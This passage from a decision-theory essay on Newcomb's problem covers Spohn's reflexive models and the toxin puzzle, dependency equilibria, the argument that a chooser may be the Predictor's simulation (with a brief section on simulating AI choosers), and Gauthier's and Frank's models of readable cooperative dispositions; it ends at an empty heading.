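He calls this a "shadow arrow". It means that a decision outside the graph causes both the act and the prediction, not that the act changes the past. With this arrow in place, one-boxing has the higher expected value.

Spohn defends the stipulation by considering side effects that happen after the act. The normal rule would preserve their correlation with the act, and he sees no reason to treat earlier side effects differently. But a two-boxer could agree that timing should not matter and ignore the correlation in both cases, since the act causes neither side effect. We get this result if we reverse Spohn's steps, because if we cut the act off from the decision before removing the decision, nothing connects the act to the prediction. Spohn's order makes sense if the agent controls the act only by making the decision, while the reverse order makes sense if she can still choose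 the act, whatever she decided before.

### The toxin puzzle

Spohn thinks his argument is easier to accept in Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle. In Spohn's version, a scientist pays you $10,000 if a "cerebroscope" finds that by midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. Drinking it would make you feel awful for a few hours. The difficulty, as Burgess describes, is that you know tonight that by noon you will have no reason to drink.

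If you make your decision at noon, it can affect only whether you drink and how you feel, so you should refuse. You will not have had the required intention at midnight, and you will not get the money. If you make your decision before midnight, the graph is:

Drinking ← Decision → Cerebroscope reading

If you would pay $500 to avoid the sickness and the cerebroscope is always right, deciding to drink is worth $9,500 and deciding not to drink is worth nothing. In Spohn's account, a real decision includes the intention not to reconsider, so at noon you drink the toxin.

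Spohn adds that you can choose when to decide. Deciding tonight is worth more than waiting until noon, so a rational person decides tonight. He uses this to reconcile two theories about planning. Under sophisticated choice, people predict what they will want to do later and plan around it. Under McClennen's resolute choice, they decide now what they will do later. In a reflexive model, the two differ only in when the decision takes place.

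### When the participant decides

Spohn's argument for one-boxing works only if the participant decides to take one box before the Predictor makes the forecast, this decision influences the forecast, and the participant does not decide again afterwards. If the participant decides after the forecast, Spohn's own method implies that they should take both boxes.

The scientist in the toxin puzzle asks for an early decision, but participants in Newcomb's problem might first hear about the boxes in the second room. Spohn suggests that they may have been committed to one-boxing all along, just by being rational, and that deliberation reveals this commitment to them. Similarly, most people believe there are no polar bears in Africa, although they have never considered the question. Spohn acknowledges that this may be the weak part of his account.

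The comparison makes it plausible that people have settled views on questions they have never considered, but those views may not favour one-boxing. Spohn was convinced of two-boxing for more than twenty years. A Predictor who detected this conviction during that time would have left the box empty. If Spohn had then changed his mind in the second room, it would have been too late to affect the prediction. Similarly, discovering an old commitment to one-boxing does not cause the million to be in the box, although someone who discovers one may well find the money there.

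Spohn (2003) answers that the Predictor can observe that a person is generally rational, infer that they will be rational about the boxes too, and so expect one-boxing, without having seen anyone think about the boxes. This works only if the Predictor agrees with Spohn about what rationality requires. A Predictor who agreed with Lewis would observe the same rational behaviour, expect two-boxing, and leave the opaque box empty.

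The argument also depends on how the Predictor succeeds. Spohn thinks that a forecast based on something like the shape of a person's nose could be right only by luck, and that participants should therefore assume the Predictor's method is connected to how they make decisions. But Neal's category Predictor does reliably better than chance, and it can use facts that a decision does not influence, such as height and birthplace. In that case, Eells's graph is right and Spohn would recommend two-boxing. In 2003, Spohn accepted that such a graph might apply and claimed only that participants could reasonably see their situation in the way that favours one-boxing.

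### Reconsidering the decision

Neal raises the same objection against Spohn as against Viger and colleagues, that people can change their minds after the prediction.

Spohn agrees that people can reconsider, and even that someone who makes a new decision at noon maximises expected utility by refusing the toxin. But he replies that a decision model represents the situation as the agent sees it when deciding. She cannot then expect to decide again about the same act, because if she did, she would not yet have decided. His example is a woman who sincerely promises to marry a man and, two weeks later, just as sincerely refuses. An observer can say that she decided twice, but she could not have seen it that way when she made the promise.

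This explains how a person can sincerely decide to one-box, but it doesn't give her a reason to stick to that decision. In the second room, she can build a new model with a new decision in it, and that decision won't influence the forecast. Spohn says she can do this but should not. If Neal's participants deliberate again, as his version allows, Spohn's reasoning no longer applies to them.

Other critics object that Spohn assumes people can bind themselves, when a past decision is only advice from an earlier self that they are free to ignore. Spohn addresses this in an imaginary dialogue with a sceptic, who asks whether he would need an external guarantee, such as telling a friend to return the $10,000 if he does not drink. He replies that this would mean protecting himself against his own rationality. He thinks it is enough to see that being committed is rational, and that he only has to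 guard against weakness. He thinks one-boxing takes very little willpower, since there is no disgust to overcome. Drinking the toxin takes more, and resisting the Sirens would take superhuman willpower, so Ulysses was right to have himself tied to the mast.

Spohn also points out that people often carry out plans they made much earlier, such as where to go on holiday. The sceptic suggests that they do so only because they would still choose the same plan, or because reconsidering takes effort. Spohn replies only by asking whether there are other reasons. Holiday plans are weak support for his view, because people usually still want the holiday when the time comes, whereas nobody at noon wants anything that drinking the toxin would bring about.

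### Whether this is still CDT

Some readers suspect that Spohn's theory is no longer CDT. He replies that he still rejects the general claim that evidence matters to a choice, which is why he would not tell someone with the smoking gene to abstain. He takes account of a correlation only when the agent's own decision produces it, and every arrow in his reflexive models represents ordinary causation. He also argues that two-boxing cannot define CDT, since Eells recommended two-boxing while defending EDT.

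This is a good defence of the reflexive model. If the agent's options are decisions, Lewis's formula also recommends deciding on one box, because the forecast causally depends on the decision. The defence is weaker for the ordinary model with the shadow arrow. Spohn regards the rule that anything causally independent of an act is also probabilistically independent of it as characteristic of CDT. His reduced graph formally satisfies this rule, but only because the arrow from the act to the prediction no longer means that the act influences the prediction. So Spohn keeps CDT for evaluating decisions, but gives up its usual verdict on acts.

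His theory also differs from timeless decision theory. For Spohn, a decision is a state of a particular person's mind at a particular time, so it can influence only later forecasts, not the result of a computation the Predictor has already run.

### Dependency equilibria

Spohn applies the same idea to games. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing their act while the others' behaviour stays the same, and the players' acts are probabilistically independent. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, a shorter article than the one from 2003, drops the assumption of independence. Suppose Ann and Bob share a probability distribution P over their combinations of acts. This is a dependency equilibrium if, for every act a that Ann might do with positive probability and every alternative a′,

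Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) × u(a′, b)

and the same holds for Bob. Here b runs over Bob's acts, and u is Ann's payoff. Each player therefore maximises conditional expected utility, treating their own act as evidence about the other's.

Robert Aumann's older concept, the correlated equilibrium, also allows dependence between acts. But it requires that no player could gain by switching to a different act while the probabilities for the other player stay the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always gain this way by switching from cooperation to defection, so only defection is possible in a correlated equilibrium.

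Spohn uses these payoffs, with Ann's first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let c be the probability that Bob cooperates if Ann does, and d the probability that he cooperates if she defects. Cooperating is worth 2c to Ann, and defecting is worth 3d + (1 − d), or 1 + 2d. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when

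c − d ≥ 1/2

Consider this distribution:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Ann defects | 0.08 | 0.12 |

If Ann cooperates, Bob does too with probability 0.72/0.80 = 0.9, so her expected payoff is 1.8. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 0.08/0.20 = 0.4, and her expected payoff is again 1.8. The same holds for Bob, so this is a dependency equilibrium. If Ann ignored the dependence and used Bob's overall cooperation rate of 0.8 for both acts, she would expect a payoff of 1.6 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting.

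The example belongs to a family that Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus describe in a manuscript also called *Dependency Equilibria*. If each player cooperates with overall probability x, cooperating and defecting are both worth 1 + x. At x = 0 both players always defect and each receives 1, and at x = 1 both always cooperate and each receives 2.

If Ann is certain to cooperate, the probability of Bob's act given that she defects is undefined. Spohn therefore treats certain cooperation as the limit of distributions that give every combination of acts a positive probability. For example, suppose both players cooperate with probability 0.9898, both defect with probability 0.01, and each of the other two combinations has probability 0.0001. Cooperating is then worth almost 2 and defecting about 1.02. As defection becomes rarer in this way, the values approach 2 and 1, so mutual cooperation qualifies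 as a dependency equilibrium. Spohn proves more generally that any combination of acts qualifies if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium.

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium of this kind, so the concept allows cooperation without requiring it. To cooperate, players need a further reason to choose the better equilibrium and a strong dependence between their acts. In the earlier example of two groups with cooperation rates of 80 and 20 per cent, a cooperator's chance of having a cooperative partner was only 0.36 higher than a defector's, which is not enough with Spohn's payoffs.

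The dependence between the players' decisions also needs a cause. In 2003, Spohn drew a double arrow between the two decisions, and no arrows between the acts, to represent the players influencing each other as they decide. Spohn and colleagues suggest that two criminals might develop linked beliefs over a long career together and keep them when the police put them in separate cells. Such earlier contact can make people alike, but the causal argument for cooperating also requires that Ann's decision still influences Bob's, and a new decision by Ann cannot do that once they are in separate cells.

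Spohn accepts that if nothing links the players' decisions, both should defect. Yet he says they should regard their decisions as linked even without communication, because each can maximise conditional expected utility only if they do. The sceptic in his dialogue protests that this amounts to choosing beliefs for their benefits. Spohn denies this and says the link follows from the players' belief that they are both rational. But that belief supports cooperation only if they also think that rational players cooperate, which is the point in dispute.

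The sceptic then asks why Ann should not break the link and defect. Spohn calls this the hardest question. Someone who fails to commit early enough in the toxin puzzle loses money, but Ann's defection seems to harm only Bob. Spohn suggests that joint commitments might also be individually rational, then falls back on the claim that players may see their decisions as linked.

Dependency equilibria do not themselves require a causal link. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) uses them to represent evidential reasoning between agents whose choices are correlated. Spohn and colleagues accept that the concept builds on EDT but think the players' beliefs can have a causal basis. For a follower of CDT, that basis can justify cooperating only while her decision can still affect her partner's.

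## Not knowing whether you are the predictor's simulation

On Spohn's account, a new decision made in front of the boxes comes too late to influence the forecast. But suppose the Predictor makes each forecast by running a detailed computer simulation of the person's thoughts. The simulated person would also remember the examination and seem to be sitting in front of two boxes, and the simulated person's choice would determine whether the Predictor fills the real box. Anyone who might be the simulation therefore has an ordinary causal reason to take one box. This argument changes the participant's beliefs about who they are and when they are choosing, without changing CDT.

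### How the argument developed

In his 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He imagined a participant who bases the choice on a stray memory of summer camp, counting the letters in a few names and taking one box because the total is odd. To predict this, the Predictor would need those memories too. Aaronson called the prediction "you-complete", because anyone who could make it reliably could predict everything else about you. He concluded that such a Predictor must be running a copy of you, and that you cannot tell whether you are the copy.

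Neal had reached the same idea about twenty years earlier, in a paper that the journal *Mind* rejected. He published it in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) as a warning about fantastic thought experiments. He argued that people grant that someone can predict choices almost perfectly, then reason as if the rest of the world were unchanged. Neal also used the idea to answer the argument that a friend who can see into both boxes would always advise taking both. He replied that if you are the simulation, your friend may not be there, and that a friend who is there and understands the situation will advise you to take one box.

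In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson describes the flesh-and-blood person and the simulation as "tethered together" by common interests, and calls this the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him. Neal (2026) adds a full calculation and considers what happens if the simulations are unreliable. He finds it strange that earlier writers discussed prediction by simulation without noticing that the chooser might be the simulation. Lewis, for example, suggested using a replica to predict a choice but did not raise this possibility.

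### Whether near-perfect prediction needs a simulation

A Predictor who sorts people into categories can become more accurate by adding attributes, but Neal argues that this has a limit. A description that included the strength of individual connections in the brain would fit nobody the Predictor had observed before, so records of other people's choices would be little help. The Predictor would have to know how a brain turns such details into a decision. Small accidents can also affect the choice, such as a memory that happens to surface or a pencil lead that breaks during a calculation. Neal concludes that an accuracy of 0.9999 would require simulating both the person's thoughts and the room around them.

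The Predictor would measure the participant's brain and body in the examination room, run the simulation faster than real time, and fill the boxes before the participant reached the second room. This would be possible in principle if the world obeyed classical physics. In quantum physics, the no-cloning theorem rules out a perfect copy, because nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. A good simulation might still be possible if thought depends only on coarser features of the brain, but nobody yet knows whether it does. Neal guesses that one could create a conscious being much like the participant, but that for some participants it would quite often choose differently than they do.

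Some of Aaronson's readers doubted that prediction requires so much. One pointed out that the Predictor has to forecast only a single choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Another replied that people cannot consult every aspect of their experience when they decide. Aaronson then narrowed his claim, saying that the Predictor has to reproduce only what might affect the choice, and that the copy has to exist only while you are thinking about the boxes.

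A predictor can be modestly accurate without running a copy of the person. Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, describes a simple program that guessed which of two keys students would press next and was right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. It was right only half the time about one student, who said he "just used his free will".

A more serious difficulty, raised in another comment on the blog post, is that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the Predictor could check whether each participant accepted it. Where people hold settled views, a few questions might separate one-boxers from two-boxers almost completely, so forecasts by category could be very accurate. This is unlikely with Neal's participants, who include careful thinkers free to change their minds. But because it depends on the population, Neal's claim is a plausible conjecture about people like us, not a proof that no other method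 could work. In 2006 he put the burden on his opponents, asking them for at least a hint of a method that uses neither simulation nor influence backwards in time.

### The payoffs and the calculation

Suppose the Predictor runs one simulation and both versions of you want the real person to have as much money as possible. The table shows what the real person receives.

| | You are real; simulation takes one | You are real; simulation takes both | You are simulated; real person takes one | You are simulated; real person takes both |
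|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing is better if you are real and one-boxing is better if you are simulated, so neither dominates. If you consider the two equally likely, CDT gives:

U(one box) − U(two boxes) = ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 499,500

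R does not appear in this result. The effect of your choice is the same whatever the other version of you does, so it doesn't matter how often the two agree. The base rate of one-boxing does not matter either, because the Predictor simulates each person individually.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, derive the same figure. They note that a chooser here influences either the prediction or the real act, but never both, unlike in Spohn's theory or timeless decision theory. A participant in the forum discussion *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* objected that simulating a decision is just another form of backward causation. The reply was that a simulated chooser acts before the Predictor fills the box, so the influence runs forward in time.

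EDT also recommends one-boxing, but by a different amount. With probability R, the two versions of you choose alike, and the real person receives $1,000,000 if you take one box or $1,000 if you take both. With probability 1 − R, they choose differently. The real person then receives either nothing or $1,001,000, depending on which version took one box. You are equally likely to be either version, so this averages $500,500 whatever you choose:

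V(one box) = R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 500,500

V(two boxes) = R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 500,500

The difference is 999,000 × R. When R is close to 1, it is about twice the causal figure, because EDT counts the other version's choice as well as yours. When R is one half, your choice is no evidence about the other version's, and both theories give 499,500.

The causal figure is independent of R only if every error comes from the two versions choosing differently. Neal mentions another possibility, in which the simulation is highly accurate but a careless assistant sometimes fills the box wrongly. If the simulation is perfect and the assistant causes all the errors, a simulated choice changes the probability of a full box by only 2R − 1. The causal advantage of one-boxing is then

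½ × (2R − 1) × 1,000,000 − 500

At R = 0.9, this is $399,500. It is positive only when R is above 0.5005, which is also EDT's threshold in the standard problem.

### Three simulations and a majority vote

A Predictor whose simulations are unreliable might run several and follow the majority. Neal works out the case of three simulations when participants deliberately randomise. Suppose that the real person and each simulation independently take one box with probability p. The probability that at least two simulations do so, and that the Predictor therefore fills the box, is

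q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The real person's expected winnings are 1,000,000 × q + 1,000 × (1 − p). They are highest when

6,000,000 × p(1 − p) = 1,000

which gives p ≈ 0.99983. Expected winnings are then $1,000,000.08, or eight cents more than from always taking one box. At this probability, the real person occasionally collects the extra $1,000, while two simulations almost never take both boxes in the same run.

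Participants would reach the same answer from the inside. There are four versions of you, so you are real with probability 1/4. If you are simulated, your choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Therefore:

U(one box) − U(two boxes) = ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − ¼ × 1,000

This is zero at the same value of p. At a slightly higher probability of one-boxing, two-boxing would look better, and at a slightly lower probability, one-boxing would, so you would return to 0.99983.

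Neal takes this to refute the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who must make one choice. If all four had to act alike, the most they could get is $1,000,000, by taking one box. The extra eight cents come from occasions when they act differently. The result is still compatible with their sharing a policy. The best value of p is the one you would choose if you could set it for all four at once, and Neal assumes that each version expects the others to use the same probability. With a single simulation, q equals p, and randomising does not help.

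The formula also implies that one-boxing is worse by $250 if every version takes both boxes, since p is then zero and no single simulation can change the majority. CDT therefore permits this outcome as well as the best one, because a follower of CDT who expects the other versions to two-box has no reason to one-box, even though the real person then leaves with only $1,000.

*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor 2016) proves that, for a broad class of problems, the policy that is best in advance always passes CDT's test if choosers give more weight to possibilities that contain more copies of themselves. But worse policies can pass it too.

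In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin, Theodora, who faces the choice twice with her memory erased in between. Dorothea benefits only if Theodora cooperates both times. Theodora tends to choose as Dorothea does, but her choice is somewhat random even when Dorothea's is not. Dorothea can model this by supposing that Theodora runs three simulations of her on each occasion. There are then six simulations and one real Dorothea, so she gives herself a 1/7 chance of being the real one. CDT then permits her to always defect, with an expected payoff of about 2.08, to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, with an expected payoff of about 1.68, or to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, with an expected payoff of about 2.19. The last two payoffs are the lowest and highest she could achieve.

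### Whether the simulation is conscious

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, so a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person has experiences like that person's. Someone who rejects functionalism might think the simulation would be a "zombie", which behaves like a person but experiences nothing. Since you know you have experiences, you would then know you are not the simulation. Neal thinks you should treat such a simulation like prediction from categories, so CDT would recommend two-boxing.

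A participant who merely doubts functionalism should still take one box. If she gives it a 1 per cent chance of being true, and so gives herself a 0.5 per cent chance of being the simulation, her expected gain from one-boxing over two-boxing is 0.005 × $1,000,000 − 0.995 × $1,000, or $4,005. With these prizes, the zombie objection changes CDT's advice only for people who are almost certain that the objection is right.

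Cooper and colleagues suggest that literal simulation may be unnecessary. If you believe that something will act exactly as you do, perhaps you should treat it as a copy of yourself, even if it is only a prediction in the Predictor's mind. This would extend the argument to many more cases, but it would weaken the causal explanation. They leave open how the prediction comes to depend on the chooser, and their standard of success is the policy with the best expected results according to EDT. They acknowledge that if the Predictor relied on a person's genes, committing to one box after birth would have no causal effect. Participants who know that the Predictor only read their genes have no physical reason to suspect that they are part of the prediction process.

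### Whether it cares about the real person's money

The simulation will probably stop running soon after it chooses and will never spend any money. If it does not care what the real person receives, its choice makes no difference to anything it wants. Neal accepts that participants with this attitude should choose as though they were real. CDT then recommends two-boxing again, and EDT recommends one-boxing for the usual reasons.

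Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the simulation's thoughts are nearly identical to the real person's and it never knows that it is not the real person. He also doubts that the indifference is coherent. People change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about themselves, and not about anyone who closely resembles them, might have no reason to care about their own future either. But a simulation is not the real person's past self in the ordinary sense, and someone could care about their own future without caring about a duplicate's.

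This premise also conflicts with one of Neal's conditions for Newcomb's problem, that participants have no motive to affect what any other participant receives. If the simulation and the real person count as two participants, the condition rules out the concern the argument depends on. Aaronson avoids this by stipulating that even a simulated chooser wants to maximise the real person's earnings. Neal's 2006 paper offers a more natural solution, in which you had always intended to give the money to charity. The simulation then wants the charity to get the million as much as the real person does.

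One-boxing has a causal advantage even if the simulation cares only a little about the real person. If the simulation values each dollar the real person receives at k times the value of a dollar of its own, the advantage is ½ × (1,000,000k − 1,000), which is positive whenever k is above 0.001.

In the forum discussion *Omega lies*, one participant argues that CDT would be right to recommend two-boxing to a chooser who values simulated money as much as real money. Another replies that a simulation has no reason to value money it will not exist to enjoy. A Predictor could also simulate someone who reasons as you do but wants something else. If you knew this and noticed that you wanted the real person's money, you could infer that you were real, and CDT would again favour taking both boxes.

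### How likely you are to be the simulation

If s is your probability of being the simulation, CDT favours one-boxing when

s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000

or when s is above 1/1,001, just under 0.1 per cent. According to FQXi's *Outside the Box*, the argument implies that you should always assume you are the simulation. This is much stronger than necessary, since you can be 99 per cent sure that you are real and still expect to gain $9,010 by taking one box.

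Neal's figure of one half comes from treating two indistinguishable versions of yourself as equally likely. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) criticises a general principle of this kind proposed by Elga. He argues that such principles confuse risk, where the probabilities are known, with uncertainty, where they are not, and lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases. If he is right, participants may have no basis for the exact figure of $499,500. But anyone who uses CDT to justify two-boxing still needs a reason to be over 99.9 per cent confident that they are real.

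The probabilities are also disputed when the number of copies depends on chance. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. "Halfers" say that when she wakes, she should think the probability of heads is 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake. "Thirders" say it is 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated this many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

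Neal defends the answer of 1/3 by comparing Beauty with a sailor's child. The sailor tosses a coin to decide whether to have a child with one of two women or with both. If it lands heads, he chooses the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he has not read. His child, who has not seen the guidebook either, was certain to be born if the coin landed tails, but had only a 1/2 chance if it landed heads. The child should therefore assign heads a probability of 1/3.

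Cooper and colleagues apply both views to a Predictor that is 75% accurate. The Predictor tosses a coin, fills the box at random if it lands heads, and simulates the participant if it lands tails. Halfers think they have a 1/4 chance of being the simulation, and thirders think they have a 1/3 chance. One-boxing gains $249,250 by the first estimate and about $332,667 by the second, so CDT recommends one-boxing on either view.

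Evidence that you are real would affect what CDT recommends. Suppose the simulated room has a blue door, the real room has a red one, and both versions of you know this. Under CDT, the simulation takes one box and the real person takes both, leaving with $1,001,000. One of Aaronson's readers jokingly proposed this plan for the original problem. Aaronson replied that the real person would do the same as the simulation, which is reasonable if nothing distinguishes their situations. With different doors, however, the Predictor would be wrong about every participant who reasoned this way. To remain accurate, it has to keep participants from knowing which version they are.

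### Whether this is still Newcomb's problem

Neal requires participants to believe that they know everything about the set-up except the forecast. A participant who might be a simulation also does not know whether the Predictor has already filled the box, and Neal accepts that this could disqualify the case. If it does, he thinks a Newcomb problem with near-perfect accuracy is impossible. Only less accurate versions would remain, and in those he would take both boxes. If the case qualifies, CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box.

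Neal argues that, either way, the appeal of one-boxing when R is close to 1 no longer supports EDT over CDT. This conclusion depends on his claim that such accuracy requires simulation. If a Predictor could achieve it by detecting settled convictions, participants would know that they were real and that the boxes were already full or empty, and the two theories would disagree as before.

Neal sets aside the more extreme worry that there may be no real participant and no real money. This possibility would not reverse CDT's recommendation. If nobody can receive the money, neither choice affects how much anyone gets, so only the possibilities with a real participant matter.

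### Artificial choosers

The physical obstacles to copying a human brain do not apply to an AI running on a standard digital computer. Neal points out that a Predictor could forecast the AI's choice perfectly by copying its exact state, placing the copy in an identical artificial environment, and running it on a faster computer. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) also name accurate simulation as one way AI agents' interactions could differ from those between people.

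Neal does not say how such a chooser should decide. He regards this as a different problem, and is unsure whether two computers running the same program in identical environments would produce two conscious beings or one. If two, he asks whether a single computer that performs every operation twice, to catch hardware errors, also produces two. If one, he asks whether a barely perceptible difference in colour between the environments would make it two. He also wonders whether the answer matters. His calculation for human participants assumes an equal chance of being either of two beings, so it does not directly apply when there may be only one.

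## Cooperation between players who can read each other

A chooser who might be the Predictor's simulation has a causal reason to take one box, because the choice may come before the Predictor fills the box. Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can have a similar reason to cooperate, even if they are sure who they are. If one player can tell what the other is like or about to do while there is still time to respond, one player's cooperation can cause the other's. Although similar, Neal's embezzlers, Alice and Sue, could not influence each other this way, because neither could detect anything about the other.

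### Constrained maximisers

Gauthier gave the best-known argument of this kind in a 1986 book on morality and rational choice. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, explains it using Thomas Hobbes's state of nature. Armed people would all be safer if everyone gave up force, but each does better by keeping it, whatever the others do. Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser chooses the act with the highest expected value, so she always defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else.

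If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, two constrained maximisers cooperate and every other pair defects. A constrained maximiser never does worse than a straightforward one, and does better whenever she meets another constrained maximiser.

Gauthier accepts that real people are only "translucent", meaning that others can identify their dispositions with some accuracy but make mistakes. To see when the constrained disposition still pays, scale the payoffs so that defecting against a cooperator is worth 1 and cooperating with a defector is worth 0. Mutual cooperation is worth u″ and mutual defection u′, with u″ greater than u′. Three probabilities matter:

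- r, the share of constrained maximisers in the population
- p, the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate
- q, the chance that a constrained maximiser cooperates with a straightforward one by mistake

In all other cases, both players defect. The expected payoffs are:

E(constrained) = u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

E(straightforward) = u′ + rq(1 − u′)

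A constrained maximiser gains u″ − u′ whenever she cooperates with another of her kind, and loses u′ whenever a straightforward maximiser exploits her. A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u′ from each exploitation. The constrained disposition therefore has the higher payoff when

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′))

If u′ = 1/3 and u″ = 2/3, the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/r. So p must be more than 3 times q when half the population are constrained maximisers, and more than 11 times q when only one in ten are. The table shows the expected payoffs when p = 0.6 and q = 0.1.

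| Share of constrained maximisers | Constrained | Straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.323 | 0.340 |
| 0.2 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.367 |
| 0.9 | 0.510 | 0.393 |

People read each other equally well in every row, so here the base rate alone determines which disposition is better. In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden quotes Gauthier's admission that constrained maximisation would not be advantageous "in a world of Fooles", his name for straightforward maximisers. Gauthier thought the real world was more favourable, but Sugden points out that he supported this only with informal speculation about how readable people are and how many are constrained maximisers.

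The base rate matters much less with Newcomb's prizes. Even if only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, p has to be only about 1 per cent larger than q. A constrained maximiser loses $1,000 when someone exploits her, but gains $999,000 when she and another constrained maximiser cooperate instead of defecting.

According to Koons (1994), Gauthier's central claim is that others are more likely to take me for a constrained maximiser if I really am one. The argument is causal only if p and q describe what would happen after someone changed disposition, as Δ does in Sjölander's model. If people recognised constrained maximisers only by a regional accent, a newcomer who adopted the disposition would keep his old accent and gain nothing.

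### When both players choose a disposition

Mintoff objects that Gauthier treats other people's dispositions as fixed while one person chooses hers, even though the others face the same choice. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, similarly argues that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to one person joining a population of simple rule-followers. Two rational people who confront each other will both choose the constrained disposition only under very demanding assumptions.

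The difficulty is visible in the payoffs to one of two people who choose dispositions at the same time, again with p = 0.6 and q = 0.1:

| | Other person is constrained | Other person is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| I am constrained | 0.533 | 0.300 |
| I am straightforward | 0.400 | 0.333 |

Each person does best to match the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only if neither goes off to hunt hares. It has two stable outcomes, one where both are constrained and one where both are straightforward. On Gauthier's argument, rational players can therefore cooperate, but each still needs a reason to expect the other to be constrained.

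Franssen also refines Gauthier's model to allow for accidental exploitation. For example, one constrained maximiser might recognise another who fails to recognise her. With the payoffs used here, such accidents would slightly help constrained maximisers, because each would be as likely to receive 1 as 0, for an average of 1/2, compared with 1/3 from mutual defection.

Mintoff raises another problem, which arises even if all players can see each other's dispositions. Constrained maximisers cooperate only if they expect the other player to, so two of them might each wait for the other and fail to cooperate. Defining them instead as people who cooperate with constrained maximisers would be circular. Mintoff discusses a proposal by the philosopher Richmond Campbell, in which constrained maximisers share some further property and cooperate with anyone who has it. One candidate, which gives players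 something definite to detect, is being ready to cooperate when the other person has cooperated first.

### Frank's model of costly detection

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) explains how people might come to have readable dispositions. He observes that a blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but people known to blush are easier to trust. He argues that some tastes and emotions are useful because they commit people to acts that will later seem unattractive. For example, someone who would feel guilty about cheating a partner may keep an agreement when cheating would pay more.

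In Frank's model, detection is imperfect and takes effort, which lets cooperators and defectors coexist. A simple version with the same payoffs of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 shows why. Suppose a cooperator can give up 1/6 to check possible partners and deal only with other cooperators. She then receives 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2. If she accepts anyone without checking, she receives 2r/3 on average, where r is the share of cooperators. Checking is therefore worthwhile when r is below 3/4.

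When cooperators make up less than 3/4 of the population, they check and receive 1/2, while defectors can deal only with each other and receive 1/3. If more successful types become more common, through inheritance or imitation, the share of cooperators rises. Above 3/4, cooperators stop checking. Defectors then average more than 5/6 and cooperators at most 2/3, so the share of cooperators falls. The population settles at about three-quarters cooperators. If checking subtracted more than 1/3 from their payoff, cooperators who checked would still do worse than defectors, and cooperators would die out.

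In this model, cooperators and defectors earn the same on average at the stable mix. Comparing their earnings would therefore show no advantage to cooperating, even though cooperators survive only because others can detect them. Cooperators earn more than defectors only while they are rarer than in the stable mix.

Guilt can also change what a player wants, as integrity does for Schwarz's promise-keepers. If a player would rather cooperate than cheat a cooperator, the monetary payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma but her preferences don't, so under CDT she should cooperate with a partner she trusts to cooperate.

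### Mimicry

Defectors can benefit from copying a visible sign of cooperativeness. If they copy it perfectly, constrained maximisers cooperate with them as often as with each other, so q equals p. Gauthier's condition then fails in every Prisoner's Dilemma, because (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) is always greater than 1.

Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, doubts that evolution would make people's intentions readable. If every conditional cooperator had a green beard, defectors with green beards would have an advantage, and the beard would stop being informative. But some signs may be harder to copy than others. Wärneryd mentions the psychologist Paul Ekman's finding, on which Frank's argument relies, that people often reveal lies through facial expressions they can't consciously control. Defectors who could suppress such expressions would still gain from it, so Frank's argument depends on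 how difficult or disadvantageous it is to suppress them.

Mimicry can also help cooperation begin. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes a "secret handshake", an idea from Arthur Robson's 1990 work. In a population of defectors, a few mutants recognise and cooperate with one another but defect against everyone else. No defector knows the handshake yet, so q is zero, and the mutants gain however rare they are. Their advantage lasts until someone learns to give the handshake and then defect.

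### Translucent players

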